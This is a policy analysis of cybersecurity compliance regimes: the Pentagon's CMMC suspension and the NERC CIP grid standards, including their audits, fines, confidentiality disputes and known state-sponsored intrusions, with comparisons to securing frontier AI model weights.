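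The Cyber AB maintains that there is "absolutely no substitute for third-party verification". It sees only three ways to check contractors: self-assessment, government inspection, or assessment by accredited outsiders. It argues that self-assessment has already failed, even with the threat of prosecution for false claims, and that the government has good inspectors but could not hire enough of them for the whole industry.

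The Cyber AB is the only body that accredits these outside assessors, so it has an obvious interest in favouring them over self-assessment. Its account of its own experience is still persuasive, partly because it is unflattering. It admits that its self-assessments lacked the rigour of the outside practice assessment and the official one that followed. It also explains that this is likely to happen elsewhere, because the IT staff who assess their own company answer to its leaders, who may blame them for every gap.

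The 2019 audit and the MORSECORP case both support the Cyber AB here.

The Cyber AB is less convincing when it presents 2,000 certificates as a sign that the programme works, because they show that contractors can pass, but not that those who pass are hard to break into. Assessors also have a commercial reason to be lenient when the company they assess chooses and pays them. The Pentagon's plan reduced that risk at Level 3 by having government staff do the assessments.

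Davies's objection to snapshots also applies to the self-assessments that remain during the suspension. Contractors at Level 2 still assess themselves once every three years and affirm their compliance annually. The 110 requirements still apply, so most of the paperwork remains. Continuous monitoring could answer her criticism, but the Pentagon removed the outside assessment before it had a replacement.

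Others who want reform would keep the checks. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, Arrington (2026), a former Pentagon chief information officer, opposes loosening the standard now. The Professional Services Council, a trade group for government contractors, called on the Pentagon "to improve execution, not to postpone or weaken the requirements", according to a timeline by the compliance software company Secureframe (2026).

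### The reform task force

Davies set up a CMMC Reform Task Force on the day of the suspension and gave it 60 days to recommend "realistic, scalable security measures", according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026). The Pentagon asked the industry for comments by 14 August and received more than 1,100 responses, running to over 10,000 pages. At least another 3,000 people attended meetings around the country.

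Davies said that more than half of the respondents supported the pause and some degree of reform. This is good evidence that contractors found the programme burdensome, but weak evidence about whether the assessments improved security, because many respondents were companies that would have had to pay for them. C3PAOs asked how the Pentagon would now prove that contractors follow the rules, and Davies acknowledged that this was unresolved.

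One complaint was that Pentagon offices label sensitive information inconsistently, so contractors cannot always tell what they must protect. Several groups said large contractors respond by imposing CMMC on all their suppliers, including some that will never handle sensitive information. Better labelling could therefore reduce the cost and number of assessments without lowering the standard for anyone who holds such information.

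The task force took more than 60 days to produce results. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (27 October 2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address long-standing problems in the programme.

Any larger change may take years. The Cyber AB expects a redesign would probably require new regulations, and the last redesign took four years to go from announcement to appearing in contracts. The outcome also matters to AI companies with defence contracts, because a 2025 law extends CMMC to AI.

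Large contractors may still demand an outside assessment from their suppliers during the suspension, according to the law firm Taft's guide, *DoW Review Pauses Parts of the CMMC Program*. Some suppliers may therefore need a certificate to keep a customer even though the government no longer asks for one.

### Breaches at certified companies

It is too early to tell from breach records whether certified companies are harder to break into. Contractors first received certificates in early 2025, so even the oldest certificates were less than two years old in late 2026. A state-level attacker can remain undetected for much of that time.

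Comparing certified companies with uncertified ones would also be misleading at this stage. Companies that sought certificates before they had to were probably better prepared than the rest, which would make certification look more effective than it is. They may also hold more valuable information and attract more attacks, which would make it look less effective.

A certificate does not necessarily cover a company's whole network. The Pentagon records each assessment against a particular information system (Federal Register, 2025), and a company can keep its sensitive defence work on a separate system, as the Cyber AB did when it prepared for its own assessment. If hackers stole data from a certified company, investigators would have to establish which system the hackers had entered before anyone could conclude that certification had failed.

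In any case, few contractors disclose incidents. If the 126 contractors that disclosed incidents between March 2015 and June 2018 all came from the 12,075 companies with contracts worth at least $1 million, about 0.3% of those companies disclosed an incident each year. At that rate, if 2,000 companies had been certified for nine months on average, about five would have disclosed an incident while certified. Even if certification had halved the risk, the difference would be two or three companies, which could easily be chance.

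## NERC CIP: how the grid's security rules are written, scoped and audited

Since July 2009, outside auditors have checked whether North American electric utilities follow mandatory cybersecurity standards, and regulators can fine those that do not. The standards, known as CIP (Critical Infrastructure Protection), cover the high-voltage grid, including its larger power stations, transmission lines and control centres, but not the local lines that deliver power to homes. Utilities have had 17 years of the kind of outside check that the Pentagon suspended before it was widely applied.

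### An industry that votes on its own rules

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Overgrown trees and a failed alarm system caused it, not hackers. The grid's reliability standards were voluntary at the time. Congress made them mandatory in the Energy Policy Act of 2005 and allowed them to cover cybersecurity.

Under the Act, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit that grew out of the industry, drafts the standards. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them or sends them back. FERC can order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject but cannot write one itself. Regional bodies under NERC carry out most of the audits.

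Utilities vote on each draft, which needs a two-thirds majority. In a recent ballot, 251 companies voted and the draft won 87% approval, according to the *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2026) from IESO, Ontario's grid operator. NERC's board then adopts the draft and submits it to FERC.

Mitch and colleagues considered a certification scheme run by AI developers themselves. They expected that companies might follow their own rules more faithfully, but that those rules would be more lenient. The grid's arrangement is meant to keep the better compliance while limiting the leniency, since utilities supply the expertise and a federal regulator can reject a weak draft.

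Some AI developers may soon deal with NERC directly. In July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to write reliability standards for data centres (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards for Data Center and Other Computational Loads*). These standards are meant to protect the grid, not the model weights stored in the data centres.

### One rule, from threat to deadline

For years the CIP standards required a utility to guard the "electronic security perimeter" around its control systems, but not to monitor traffic between the machines inside. An intruder who got past the perimeter could move from one machine to the next unnoticed.

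The SolarWinds attack, which became public in December 2020, showed how easily attackers could get past a network's defences. Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in a routine software update, which thousands of organisations then installed. FERC's order, *Internal Network Security Monitoring for High and Medium Impact Bulk Electric System Cyber Systems*, gave NERC 15 months to submit a standard requiring utilities to monitor their internal networks.

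| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2020 | The SolarWinds attack becomes public |
| January 2022 | FERC proposes a monitoring rule |
| January 2023 | FERC orders NERC to write one |
| June 2024 | NERC submits its draft, CIP-015-1 |
| June 2025 | FERC approves the draft but orders a wider version |
| August 2026 | FERC approves the wider version, CIP-015-2 |
| October 2028 | Major control centres must monitor traffic inside the perimeter |
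| October 2029 | They must also monitor the systems that control logins and doors |
| October 2030 | Other important sites must monitor traffic inside the perimeter |
| October 2031 | Those sites must also monitor their login and door systems |

Texas RE's *Internal Network Security Monitoring*, a presentation by the regional body for Texas, and Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* (2026) list the compliance dates. The first date is five years and eight months after FERC's order, and the last is three years after the first. The whole rule will therefore bind utilities almost eleven years after the SolarWinds attack.

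Of the 68 months between the order and the first deadline, the longest part is the 39 months utilities have to comply. NERC took 17 months to write the standard, and FERC took 12 to approve it. NERC's *Implementation Plan* explains that utilities may have to rearrange their networks and shut down working equipment to install sensors, and such outages are hard to schedule.

On the grid's timetable, a rule ordered in January 2023, two months before OpenAI released GPT-4, would still not be in force. A frontier developer could probably comply with a similar rule sooner, because it has no power station to shut down.

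The rule also needed a second version because NERC's draft covered less than FERC wanted. FERC had ordered monitoring throughout the "CIP-networked environment", a term it did not define, and NERC took this to mean the area inside the perimeter. FERC explained in *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025) that the term also included systems outside the perimeter that check logins and control doors. An intruder who takes over a login system can enter the perimeter as a trusted user.

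Utility trade associations wanted to exclude those systems. They cited limited budgets and staff, and warned that more monitoring would produce more false alarms, which tired analysts might start to ignore. They proposed a study of the threat first. FERC considered the threat already well established, partly because two of the three incidents in NERC's report for 2024 were attempts to compromise such systems.

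This episode is some evidence that industry-written rules are lenient, although FERC was partly to blame for not defining its term. The federal check also worked, since NERC and FERC completed the wider version in under 14 months and the utilities voted for it.

Other changes have taken longer. In March 2026, FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved 11 revised standards that adapt the rules to virtualization, a long-established technique in which one physical computer runs as several separate ones. NERC's drafting project began in 2016, and the standards take effect in July 2028.

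### Utilities that owned nothing critical

The first CIP standards let utilities decide which of their equipment was covered. NERC submitted the eight standards in August 2006 to replace a voluntary one. According to FERC, CIP-002-1 had each company identify its critical assets using a risk assessment it designed itself. A company that found no critical computer systems was exempt from almost all the other requirements.

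Many companies reported no critical assets in a survey covering the second half of 2008. Michael Assante, NERC's chief security officer, published the results in a letter to the industry, *Critical Cyber Asset Identification* (2009). Only 31% of separate companies reported at least one critical asset, and 23% reported a critical computer system. The share reporting a critical asset was 29% among companies that own or operate power stations and just under 63% among owners of transmission lines.

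Assante noted that most small companies had nothing that deserved top priority, so low overall figures were partly a sign that the rules were working. He was more concerned about the figures for power stations and transmission lines. NERC planned to check whether 73% of the companies in two large groups really owned nothing whose loss would affect the grid, though Assante did not accuse anyone of cheating.

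He attributed this to engineers applying a sound habit to the wrong problem. They design the grid to survive the loss of its most important component, so hardly any component seems critical by itself. This approach works for storms and equipment failures, which usually strike one place at a time. But a hacker can attack many substations at once, and can misuse equipment rather than just switch it off.

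Assante thought companies had started by assuming nothing was critical and then added items to the list. He suggested they instead assume everything was critical until they could show otherwise.

Utilities also had a financial reason to keep their lists short, since each system they listed as critical brought new duties. In a letter, FERC (2009) called the survey results "of significant concern." It noted that the standards gave utilities "significant discretion" and that it had already told NERC to add an outside review of the lists.

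### High, medium and low impact

NERC replaced the companies' own risk assessments with fixed criteria, which took effect in July 2016, seven years after Assante's letter. Utilities now rate each computer system as high, medium or low impact according to what it controls. High-impact systems are mostly in the largest control centres. Medium-impact systems include those that could affect 1,500 megawatts or more at a single power station. All other systems on the high-voltage grid are low impact.

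Most systems fall into the lowest category. FERC counted about 1,636 US companies subject to the CIP standards in April 2025. It estimated that 400 of them, about a quarter, would have to follow the new monitoring rule, which covers high-impact systems and those medium-impact systems that outside networks can reach.

For low-impact systems, a utility must train staff in security, control who can enter the site, limit electronic access, manage laptops and USB sticks, and have a plan for responding to incidents. It does not have to follow the standards' schedule for fixing software flaws or list the systems individually, though it must list the sites that contain them.

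Fixed criteria leave less room for judgement, but utilities still apply the criteria themselves. FERC's audits in the year to September 2026 found several power-plant operators that had each rated their systems as low impact, although an affiliate or contractor controlled their plants from a single point. Together, the plants met the criteria for medium impact. Auditors also found new solar, wind or battery plants that started selling power before their owners had rated their systems. One company operated above the size threshold for more than a year before it registered with NERC, according to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* (2026), a consultant's summary.

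Regulators are also still adjusting how they classify sites. In March 2026 FERC approved a new definition of "control centre" to help companies identify sites that need more protection (FERC, 2026). According to the regulation tracker PolicyRisk, the same standard gives a control centre points for the transmission lines it monitors, weighted by voltage, and sets the threshold between low and medium impact at 6,000 points.

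A mandate for AI developers would also have to define its scope, but rating facilities by size would work less well. An attack on one small power station does limited damage, so its owner can reasonably face fewer requirements. A stolen copy of a frontier model's weights, however, is equally useful wherever the thief found it. Any research server or cloud provider's backup that held the full weights would therefore need the same protection as the main store.

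### Many small sites at once

Rating power stations by size also leaves the grid open to the attack that worried Assante. Three separate 1,000-megawatt stations would normally each count as low impact, but a hacker who disabled all three would cut off twice as much power as the threshold for a medium-impact station. GAO found in 2019 that the analysis behind the thresholds did not cover a coordinated attack on scattered sites.

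*Compliance Cautions*, a 2020 study of compliance rules by Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, reports a related objection from an auditor who had helped to write the CIP standards. He wanted the same controls at every site, because attackers can use public information to work out which sites have the fewest requirements and which safeguards those sites are likely to lack.

NERC and FERC have instead added duties for low-impact sites one at a time. In March 2023 FERC approved CIP-003-9, which covers suppliers' remote access to a utility's equipment, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems* (2023). The standard took effect on 1 April 2026.

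The next version, CIP-003-11, extends the protection to all remote users. Utilities will have to verify who is connecting, protect passwords and other credentials as they cross the network, and detect malicious traffic to or from low-impact sites. The standard is based on recommendations from October 2022. FERC approved it in *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026), and NERC's *CIP-003-11 Implementation Plan* (2024) gives utilities until at least April 2029 to comply.

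Two members of the public, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, told FERC that the new version was still too weak. Haddad called it a "detection-only approach" because it would require utilities to detect intruders but set no deadline for removing them. FERC acknowledged that the standard contains no specific duty to respond unless the intrusion disrupts a system. It approved the standard anyway, pointing out that low-impact sites must already have response plans and that NERC intends to write guidance on improving them.

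### How an auditor checks software updates

An on-site audit typically takes place every three years, lasts a week and involves four to seven auditors. The auditor who spoke to Stevens and colleagues said utilities often spend a year preparing. Utilities know much of what the auditors will ask, because NERC publishes its audit worksheets. The worksheets for the 11 standards on virtual machines were available almost two years before the standards take effect, according to the *CMEP August 2026 Update Letter* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, another of the regional bodies.

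The rule on fixing software flaws in CIP-007-6 is a good example of a prescriptive standard. It applies to high- and medium-impact systems and sets a repeating 35-day schedule.

| What the utility must do | Deadline | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Identify where security updates for its software come from | None stated | A list of sources, or proof that none exists |
| Check those sources for new updates and decide which ones apply | Every 35 days | Dated records of each check |
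| Install each update that applies, or write a plan to reduce the risk another way | 35 days after the check | Installation logs or a dated plan |
| Carry out the plan | The date in the plan, which a senior manager can extend | Records of the completed work |

An auditor can verify all of this from documents. FERC confirms that auditors rely on a company's documentation to decide whether it complies with a standard.

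A utility can pass such an audit while exposed to a known flaw. If a supplier releases an update the day after a check, the utility can wait almost 35 days to evaluate it and another 35 to install it. Hackers would have about 70 days to exploit the flaw, even though the utility met every deadline. The utility could also write a plan instead of installing the update, and the standard sets no limit on how long a plan can last.

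If a supplier has gone out of business or stopped supporting a product, the utility only needs to show that no source of updates exists. The auditor in the *Compliance Cautions* study said such a component would very probably remain unprotected against every flaw discovered later.

A well-protected utility can also fail an audit. Suppose it installs every update on the day of release but loses the dated record of one monthly check for new updates. It has no known flaws left to fix, but it cannot prove that it followed the schedule. It would also fail if it made a check on day 36, one day late, even if suppliers had released nothing new.

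The schedule does mean that nobody has to argue over what counts as "prompt", and it makes it hard for a utility to hide that it has ignored updates for a year. Under this rule, the defence contractor that had left a 2011 fix uninstalled would have needed years of dated plans to justify the delay.

Grid operators also have good reasons to delay an update. In March 2008 a software update led to the shutdown of a nuclear power plant. The electricity supply does not depend on model weights, so a frontier developer could accept more interruptions to fix vulnerabilities sooner.

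### Flaws in a standard followed to the letter

Stevens and colleagues asked what security problems would remain in an organisation that complied perfectly. Six researchers examined three US standards line by line, treating each as a literal checklist because experts confirmed that auditors use them that way. Four of the researchers read CIP-007-6, which covers updates, malicious software, activity logs and user accounts. They recorded problems independently, kept only those they all agreed on, and rated each by its likelihood and potential damage.

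| Standard | Controls | Problems | Extremely high risk | High | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US tax data (IRS Publication 1075) | 309 | 81 | 2 | 13 | 32 | 34 |
| Payment cards (PCI DSS) | 851 | 46 | 0 | 8 | 22 | 16 |
| Electric grid (CIP-007-6) | 79 | 21 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The researchers judged the grid standard to be the strongest of the three. It has the fewest problems in total, but that alone does not justify the ranking, because it is also by far the shortest. It has roughly one problem for every four controls, which is about the same rate as the tax standard and about five times the rate of the payment card standard. This comparison is also rough, because controls differ in size.

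Twenty of the 21 problems in CIP-007-6 were instructions that left out something a secure process needs. Seven of the 21 involved vague terms such as "when feasible" or "unnecessary". For example, a utility must limit failed login attempts, or raise an alert after too many, only where feasible. The one problem that was not an omission was a similar exception, which allows old equipment to operate without any user login if it cannot support one.

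Such wording also makes a standard harder to enforce, because the utility judges what its own equipment can do. The 11 revised standards on virtual machines include a new exception, "per system capability", which a utility could apply without seeking approval. FERC approved the standards but had concerns about that phrase.

The researchers thought the most serious problem was that utilities did not have to test updates on a copy of their systems before installing them. That criticism comes from reading one document in isolation. A companion standard, CIP-010, does require tests before such changes, though only for high-impact systems.

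The auditor who helped to write the CIP standards reviewed nine of the 21 problems, including the five most serious. He confirmed one from experience, considered seven plausible and rejected one. An expert on the payment card standard, by contrast, confirmed 18 of 20. The grid auditor considered the problems less likely to cause harm than the researchers did, because other CIP standards cover some of the gaps. He was only one person and had helped to write the rules, but his objection is reasonable.

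The researchers had argued that a loophole in the rule on updates could let a utility avoid installing them by failing to name a source for them. He rejected this, replying that a utility must either name a source for each item or prove that none exists.

The problem he confirmed is that utilities have to keep activity logs for only 90 days. An intruder may remain in a network for years, so the record of how they got in may be gone by the time anyone notices. He said many devices on the grid cannot store more than that. Utilities could copy the logs to a separate machine, but most are unwilling to, partly because auditors could then find faults with that machine too.

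His last point is a serious criticism, because a rule meant to improve security discourages utilities from installing something useful. A frontier developer would need records going back a long time to investigate a theft by a foreign intelligence service. A mandate could avoid this problem by requiring long-term storage, so that a developer gains nothing by leaving it out.

The researchers found no clear channel for reporting flaws in any of the three standards. The auditor promised to raise their findings with the groups that revise the CIP standards, but the next revision was still years away.

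### What compliance costs

FERC has to estimate the paperwork that its rules create. It estimates that paperwork for the CIP standards takes 833,369 hours and costs $64.4 million a year across 1,492 companies, an average of about 559 hours and $43,000 each, according to PolicyRisk's *Cyber Shields for Power Grid Get Routine Three-Year Extension*. CIP-003, which contains the duties for low-impact sites, accounts for 46% of the cost.

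FERC expected each of the 400 companies to spend 340 hours a year for three years on documentation for the first version of the network monitoring rule, or about $29,000 a year at FERC's hourly rate.

These figures cover only the documents. They leave out the sensors, software and analysts needed to detect and respond to alerts, which would probably cost much more. FERC dismissed the trade associations' warning about high costs because they had offered no evidence. But FERC itself said the benefits would outweigh the costs, and it gave no estimate of either.

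Other evidence suggests that the full burden is far greater. The auditor in the *Compliance Cautions* study said utilities spend a large part of their operating budgets on compliance. One organisation that worked with the researchers, which may not have been a utility, had assigned a tenth of its workforce to compliance alone.

Many utilities can recover such costs from customers through regulated prices. Frontier developers compete on price and speed, so they would have more reason to resist an expensive rule or do the minimum to comply.

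### The case that the rules raised a low floor

Defenders of the CIP standards can argue that critics should compare them with what utilities did before, rather than with ideal security. Until 2006 the industry had only a voluntary standard, under which companies certified themselves. The first mandatory standards let companies choose what to protect, and most reported having nothing critical. Today every registered company has at least some security duties, and the largest control centres have many. According to Ampyx Cyber, FERC's 2026 audits found that most of the audited companies' security measures met the requirements.

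Without a rule requiring internal network monitoring, many operators appear not to have bought it, years after the SolarWinds attack. Dragos found adequate monitoring in only 46% of the industrial systems it assessed. Those systems were not a random sample or limited to utilities, and Dragos sells monitoring products, so it profits from finding gaps.

GAO's 2019 review found that the CIP standards did not fully cover the Cybersecurity Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The framework is a voluntary guide on how organisations should identify risks, protect their systems, detect attacks, respond to them and recover. GAO recommended that FERC consider changing the standards to cover it more fully.

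The case for a minimum standard is also weaker for frontier developers. The CIP standards mainly brought less secure utilities up to a common minimum, but if OpenAI and Anthropic are already at about SL3, a mandate to protect against state-level attackers would have to take them well beyond what they do now.

Utilities can also treat a minimum standard as the target. The auditor who spoke to Stevens and colleagues had seen some utilities go beyond the CIP standards and systematically replace obsolete equipment, while others did only what the text required. He partly blamed the penalties, because a utility that takes extra precautions may discover a violation, report it and be fined.

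## NERC CIP: fines, secrecy and the record of intrusions

Utilities report many of their own CIP violations to regulators. NERC expects them to do so, and it also relies on scheduled audits and spot checks, as the law firm Reed Smith (2019) explains.

Two settlements from 2019 suggest how large the self-reported share of violations can be. In an April penalty notice, NERC (2019) recorded that an unnamed utility had reported all ten of its violations. However, the utility discovered them while preparing for an audit and filed most of the reports after receiving the audit notice. The other settlement imposed a record $10 million penalty on a company for 127 violations. The company reported most of them, but only audits uncovered more than a dozen others, so the self-reported share was at most about 90%.

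An upcoming audit can therefore prompt a utility to look for violations and find them before the auditors arrive. The Pentagon's planned assessments may have had a similar effect on defence contractors.

Utilities violate the CIP standards more often than the grid's other rules. In 2025 five CIP standards accounted for more than 800 violations, compared with 89 for the most-violated operations and planning standard, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025*. In the western region, CIP self-reports have risen by 50% in four years. The rise does not necessarily mean that security is getting worse, because stronger internal controls and new versions of the standards also affect how often utilities report, according to *Oversight Trends Update* (2026) from WECC, the regional body for the West.

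### A $10 million penalty and a $24.5 billion company

In 2005 Congress set the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day, and the limit has since risen with inflation. Utilities pay far less in practice. NERC handles lower-risk violations through simplified procedures, usually without a fine. In a more serious case from 2019, an unnamed company settled for $115,000 without admitting or denying the violations (NERC, *A-2 Public CIP*, 2019).

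Before 2019, the largest fine was $2.7 million, which Pacific Gas & Electric paid for leaving sensitive grid schematics on the public internet for ten weeks in 2016. A well-intentioned outside hacker found the files, which no auditor had noticed, and alerted the utility.

NERC announced the $10 million penalty in January 2019 in a partly redacted, 765-page notice that did not name the company. *Duke agreed to pay record fine for lax security* (Sobczak and Behr, 2019) identified it as Duke Energy, citing several industry sources. Duke, which supplies more than 7 million electricity customers, would not comment.

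Most of the violations took place between 2015 and 2018, and the company had still not fixed some weaknesses when NERC published the notice. *Grid regulator hits utility with record $10M fine* (Sobczak, 2019) describes several of the violations. A manager fired an employee without telling the IT help desk, so the former employee kept access to a sensitive system for three days. In July 2017, three technicians went to change passwords on relays, which cut off power when they detect a fault. The site had a dedicated laptop for this, but they used their ordinary work laptops, overlooking labels that prohibited doing so.

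NERC blamed a "lack of management engagement, support, and accountability". It also found that the company had treated compliance and security as separate matters, and that poor communication between departments had caused confusion. The company agreed to set up a central department for CIP oversight, involve senior leaders more closely and hold annual compliance drills.

The penalty averaged about $79,000 per violation. Even if every violation had lasted only one day, the original limit would have allowed a penalty of $127 million, and Duke paid less than 8% of that. Duke's 2018 revenue was $24.52 billion, according to the investment research firm Zacks, so the penalty was 0.04% of its revenue for the year, or about three and a half hours' worth. The required overhaul may well have cost more than the fine.

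An earlier fine apparently did not prevent a repeat. Regulators fined Duke $5,000 in July 2010 for the same kinds of CIP violation, according to the grid-security campaigner Mabee.

### The dispute over naming violators

Until 2020, NERC removed the company's name and sensitive details from the CIP penalty notices it published. According to the Troutman Energy Report (2019), a growing number of people filed freedom-of-information requests for the names, which prompted FERC and NERC staff to issue a joint white paper in August 2019. The staff proposed a public cover letter giving the company's name, the standards it violated and the size of the penalty. Everything else would be confidential, as the Joint Trade Associations (2019), a group of industry bodies, noted in their comments on the plan.

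The main argument for disclosure was that the public depends on the grid and has no other way to judge its regulators. In *Duke Energy Notice of Penalty Docket Shut Down!*, Mabee (2019) asked whether people had a right to know if companies were endangering their lives and if the regulation was effective. Publicity could also pressure a large company that would hardly notice the fine.

Regulators feared that disclosure would help attackers choose a target. They had kept Duke's name secret partly because the company might find more gaps in its defences during its overhaul.

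The proposal drew 77 sets of comments, and utilities objected strongly. In September 2020 the two staffs reversed their position in a second white paper, which Tyson Slocum of the consumer group Public Citizen described to Utility Dive as "a complete 180". All filings about CIP violations would now be confidential and exempt from freedom-of-information requests, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC and NERC Staff Change Course on Disclosure of CIP Violators* (2020). NERC would also stop posting the redacted notices. The staffs cited "substantial risks to the security of the Bulk-Power System" (Troutman Energy Report, 2020).

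The regulators' fear is reasonable until the company fixes the weakness, but less so afterward. The 2019 proposal would also have revealed little technical detail. An attacker who learned that a utility had violated CIP-007 would not know which of that standard's requirements it had broken, or on which systems. A long list of violations might still suggest that a company is badly managed, and management problems take longer to fix than a missing update. Publishing names after a delay of several years would have addressed much of this concern, but FERC and NERC chose permanent confidentiality.

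Regulators do name companies that break other grid rules. Entergy, for example, agreed to a $1.25 million settlement after the regional body for the Southeast accused its staff of ignoring high-priority warnings, in one case leading to a power cut for several customers. RTO Insider's *Notice of Penalty (NOP)* lists this and other cases by company.

The public now gets only totals and general lessons about compliance with the CIP standards. FERC publishes an annual summary of lessons from its confidential audits. In the 2025 summary, as in the 2026 one, FERC found that most of the audited companies' procedures met the requirements, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025*. Outsiders cannot check that judgement or see whether penalties matched the seriousness of the violations. They also cannot compare companies' violations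 with their breaches, which would help show whether compliance makes a utility harder to hack.

The CIP standards apply to so many companies that NERC can publish totals without identifying any of them. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so even an anonymous total might reveal which of them had failed to comply. Legislators could instead give an independent body, such as GAO, access to the confidential cases and ask it to report on whether the regime works.

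### Intrusions that became public

Official figures for attacks on the grid are low. Utilities reported three incidents for 2024, and all were only attempts, according to the consultant Miller in *Four Years In*. Before FERC ordered a change in 2018, utilities had to report only compromises that disrupted the grid's operations.

Utilities also share threat information through a centre called the E-ISAC. NERC keeps the centre separate from its enforcement staff so that companies will trust it. This separation probably encourages utilities to share more, but as a result enforcement staff may not learn of an intrusion that a rule violation made possible.

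Most of what the public knows about intrusions by states comes from federal investigators and security companies.

| Intrusion or campaign | Systems involved | Did CIP apply? | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragonfly, 2017 | Business networks of energy companies, including a nuclear plant's operator | Not to the business networks | Federal investigators and security researchers |
| Volt Typhoon in Littleton, Massachusetts, 2023 | A small utility's network, close to its control equipment | No | A call from the FBI |
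| Volt Typhoon and Sylvanite, 2025 | Networks of unnamed utilities, including devices connected to control systems | Unknown | Investigations by the security company Dragos |
| QTFY, disrupted in 2026 | Undisclosed systems, with power companies among the targets | Unknown | An FBI investigation |
| CyberAv3ngers, 2026 | Undisclosed systems in the energy sector | Unknown | Researchers at Palo Alto Networks |

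None of the public accounts credits a CIP audit with finding the hackers, but CIP auditors do not search a utility's network for intruders. They check whether the utility has the required safeguards, so a clean audit is weak evidence that nobody has broken in.

The Dragonfly hackers targeted several companies that own US nuclear plants. In charges unsealed in 2022, US prosecutors accused three officers of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) of taking part. The hackers used phishing emails to enter the business network of the company that runs the Wolf Creek nuclear plant in Kansas, but the computers they reached had no direct connection to the plant's control equipment. The CIP standards generally do not cover business networks, which hold email, contracts and staff records, even though an intruder may find passwords or technical drawings there.

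The best-documented case is Littleton, a town of about 10,000 people. In November 2023 an FBI agent phoned Nick Lawler, who runs the town's electricity and water utility, and told him the utility was one of about 200 victims of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US authorities link to the Chinese government. Lawler suspected a scam and began to believe the warning only after federal agents visited his office, according to the American Public Power Association.

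The hackers had exploited a firewall flaw, and an outside security provider had not finished installing a firewall update. CBS News' *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing* reports that they stole login details and posed as employees instead of installing malicious software, which might have given them away. Dragos, which was supplying new sensors to the utility, found the hackers moving between machines close to the control equipment. They took information about that equipment but no sensitive customer data. Dragos published the case to promote its products, but Lawler's account agrees with it on the main points.

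The hackers were in the network for more than 300 days. CyberInsider dates the break-in to February 2023, so the FBI called at most 289 days later. The total must therefore include part of the following month, when federal officials, with Lawler's permission, left the hackers in the network to study their methods.

Littleton's utility generates no power and is not part of the high-voltage grid, so the CIP standards did not apply to it. Even if they had applied, they might not have helped much, because such a small utility would probably have rated its systems as low impact, and the CIP schedule for installing updates does not cover low-impact systems.

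Volt Typhoon remained active in US utilities through 2025, according to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*. Dragos found that the group had begun interacting directly with devices connected to control networks and stealing sensor data. Dragos (2026) identified another group, which it calls Sylvanite, that breaks into organisations and hands its access to Volt Typhoon. SecurityBrief reports that Dragos encountered Sylvanite while responding to incidents at US electric and water utilities. Dragos did not name the victims, so outsiders cannot tell whether the CIP standards applied to them.

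In August 2026 the Justice Department seized internet domains used by QTFY, another Chinese state-sponsored group, whose victims included the Department of Energy (Justice Department, 2026). Court records also list power companies among the targets of the years-long campaign (Jones, 2026, *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*). That December, researchers warned that CyberAv3ngers, an Iran-linked group, was now targeting the energy sector. Experts blame the group for earlier attacks on US water utilities (Geller, 2026, *U.S. energy utilities in crosshairs of Iran-linked hackers*).

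CBS News found no hacked utility other than Littleton that would discuss a Chinese intrusion. Because the public record depends heavily on which utilities are willing to talk, the known cases may give a misleading picture of which kinds of utility hackers enter most often.

### Why hackers have not cut off the power

Sobczak reported in 2019 that no hacker was known to have caused a power cut in the United States. None of the later intrusions described here is known to have caused one either. Defenders of the CIP standards can reasonably cite this as evidence for the standards, particularly as the best-documented intrusions did not reach the systems that the standards cover.

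A comparison with water utilities offers some further support. Rob Lee, chief executive of Dragos, said several of the largest electricity companies can find and remove Volt Typhoon, while many water utilities will probably never be able to. Water utilities have no comparable set of mandatory federal standards. But the largest electricity companies also have far more money and staff, so the standards may explain only part of the difference. Lee expects regulations due over the next three to five years to help companies find the group.

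Attackers' restraint may better explain the absence of blackouts. In January 2019 Dan Coats, then director of national intelligence, told Congress that Russia could already disrupt a US electricity distribution network for at least a few hours. In 2024 the United States and four allies warned that Volt Typhoon was preparing for destructive attacks "in the event of a major crisis or conflict" (Fortune, 2024). Tim Haugh, a former head of the National Security Agency, told CBS News that the Littleton hackers had tried to lie dormant. He saw no economic or intelligence value in such a target and thought it would be useful only in a future crisis. China denies hacking US infrastructure.

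If these officials are right, hostile states have not yet had a strong enough reason to cut power in the United States, though they have tried elsewhere. Suspected Russian hackers cut power to more than a quarter of a million people in Ukraine in 2015 and disabled a substation near Kyiv the next year. In December 2025 hackers attacked Poland's grid with software designed to destroy data, but caused no widespread disruption. Britain and the European Union blamed Centre 16 of the FSB, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB* (2026). US prosecutors had linked the same unit to Dragonfly. A suspected state-linked cyberattack also disabled a British power facility for days, according to Jones's *UK power facility disabled for days after suspected state-linked cyberattack* (August 2026).

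The limited scope of the CIP standards also makes the record hard to interpret. The standards did not apply at Littleton or on Wolf Creek's business network, so the intrusions there do not show that the standards failed. They would show that the standards work only if the hackers also tried to enter covered systems and could not, and hackers who wanted access for a later crisis might have had no reason to try.

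Some hackers may also be inside covered systems undetected. Lee said there are compromised sites in the United States and other NATO countries that "we will never find". Volt Typhoon had been in some American networks for at least five years when the warning was issued in 2024. Such intruders are harder to find because activity logs are kept only briefly and internal monitoring is not required until 2028, so the evidence is least complete for the most important systems.

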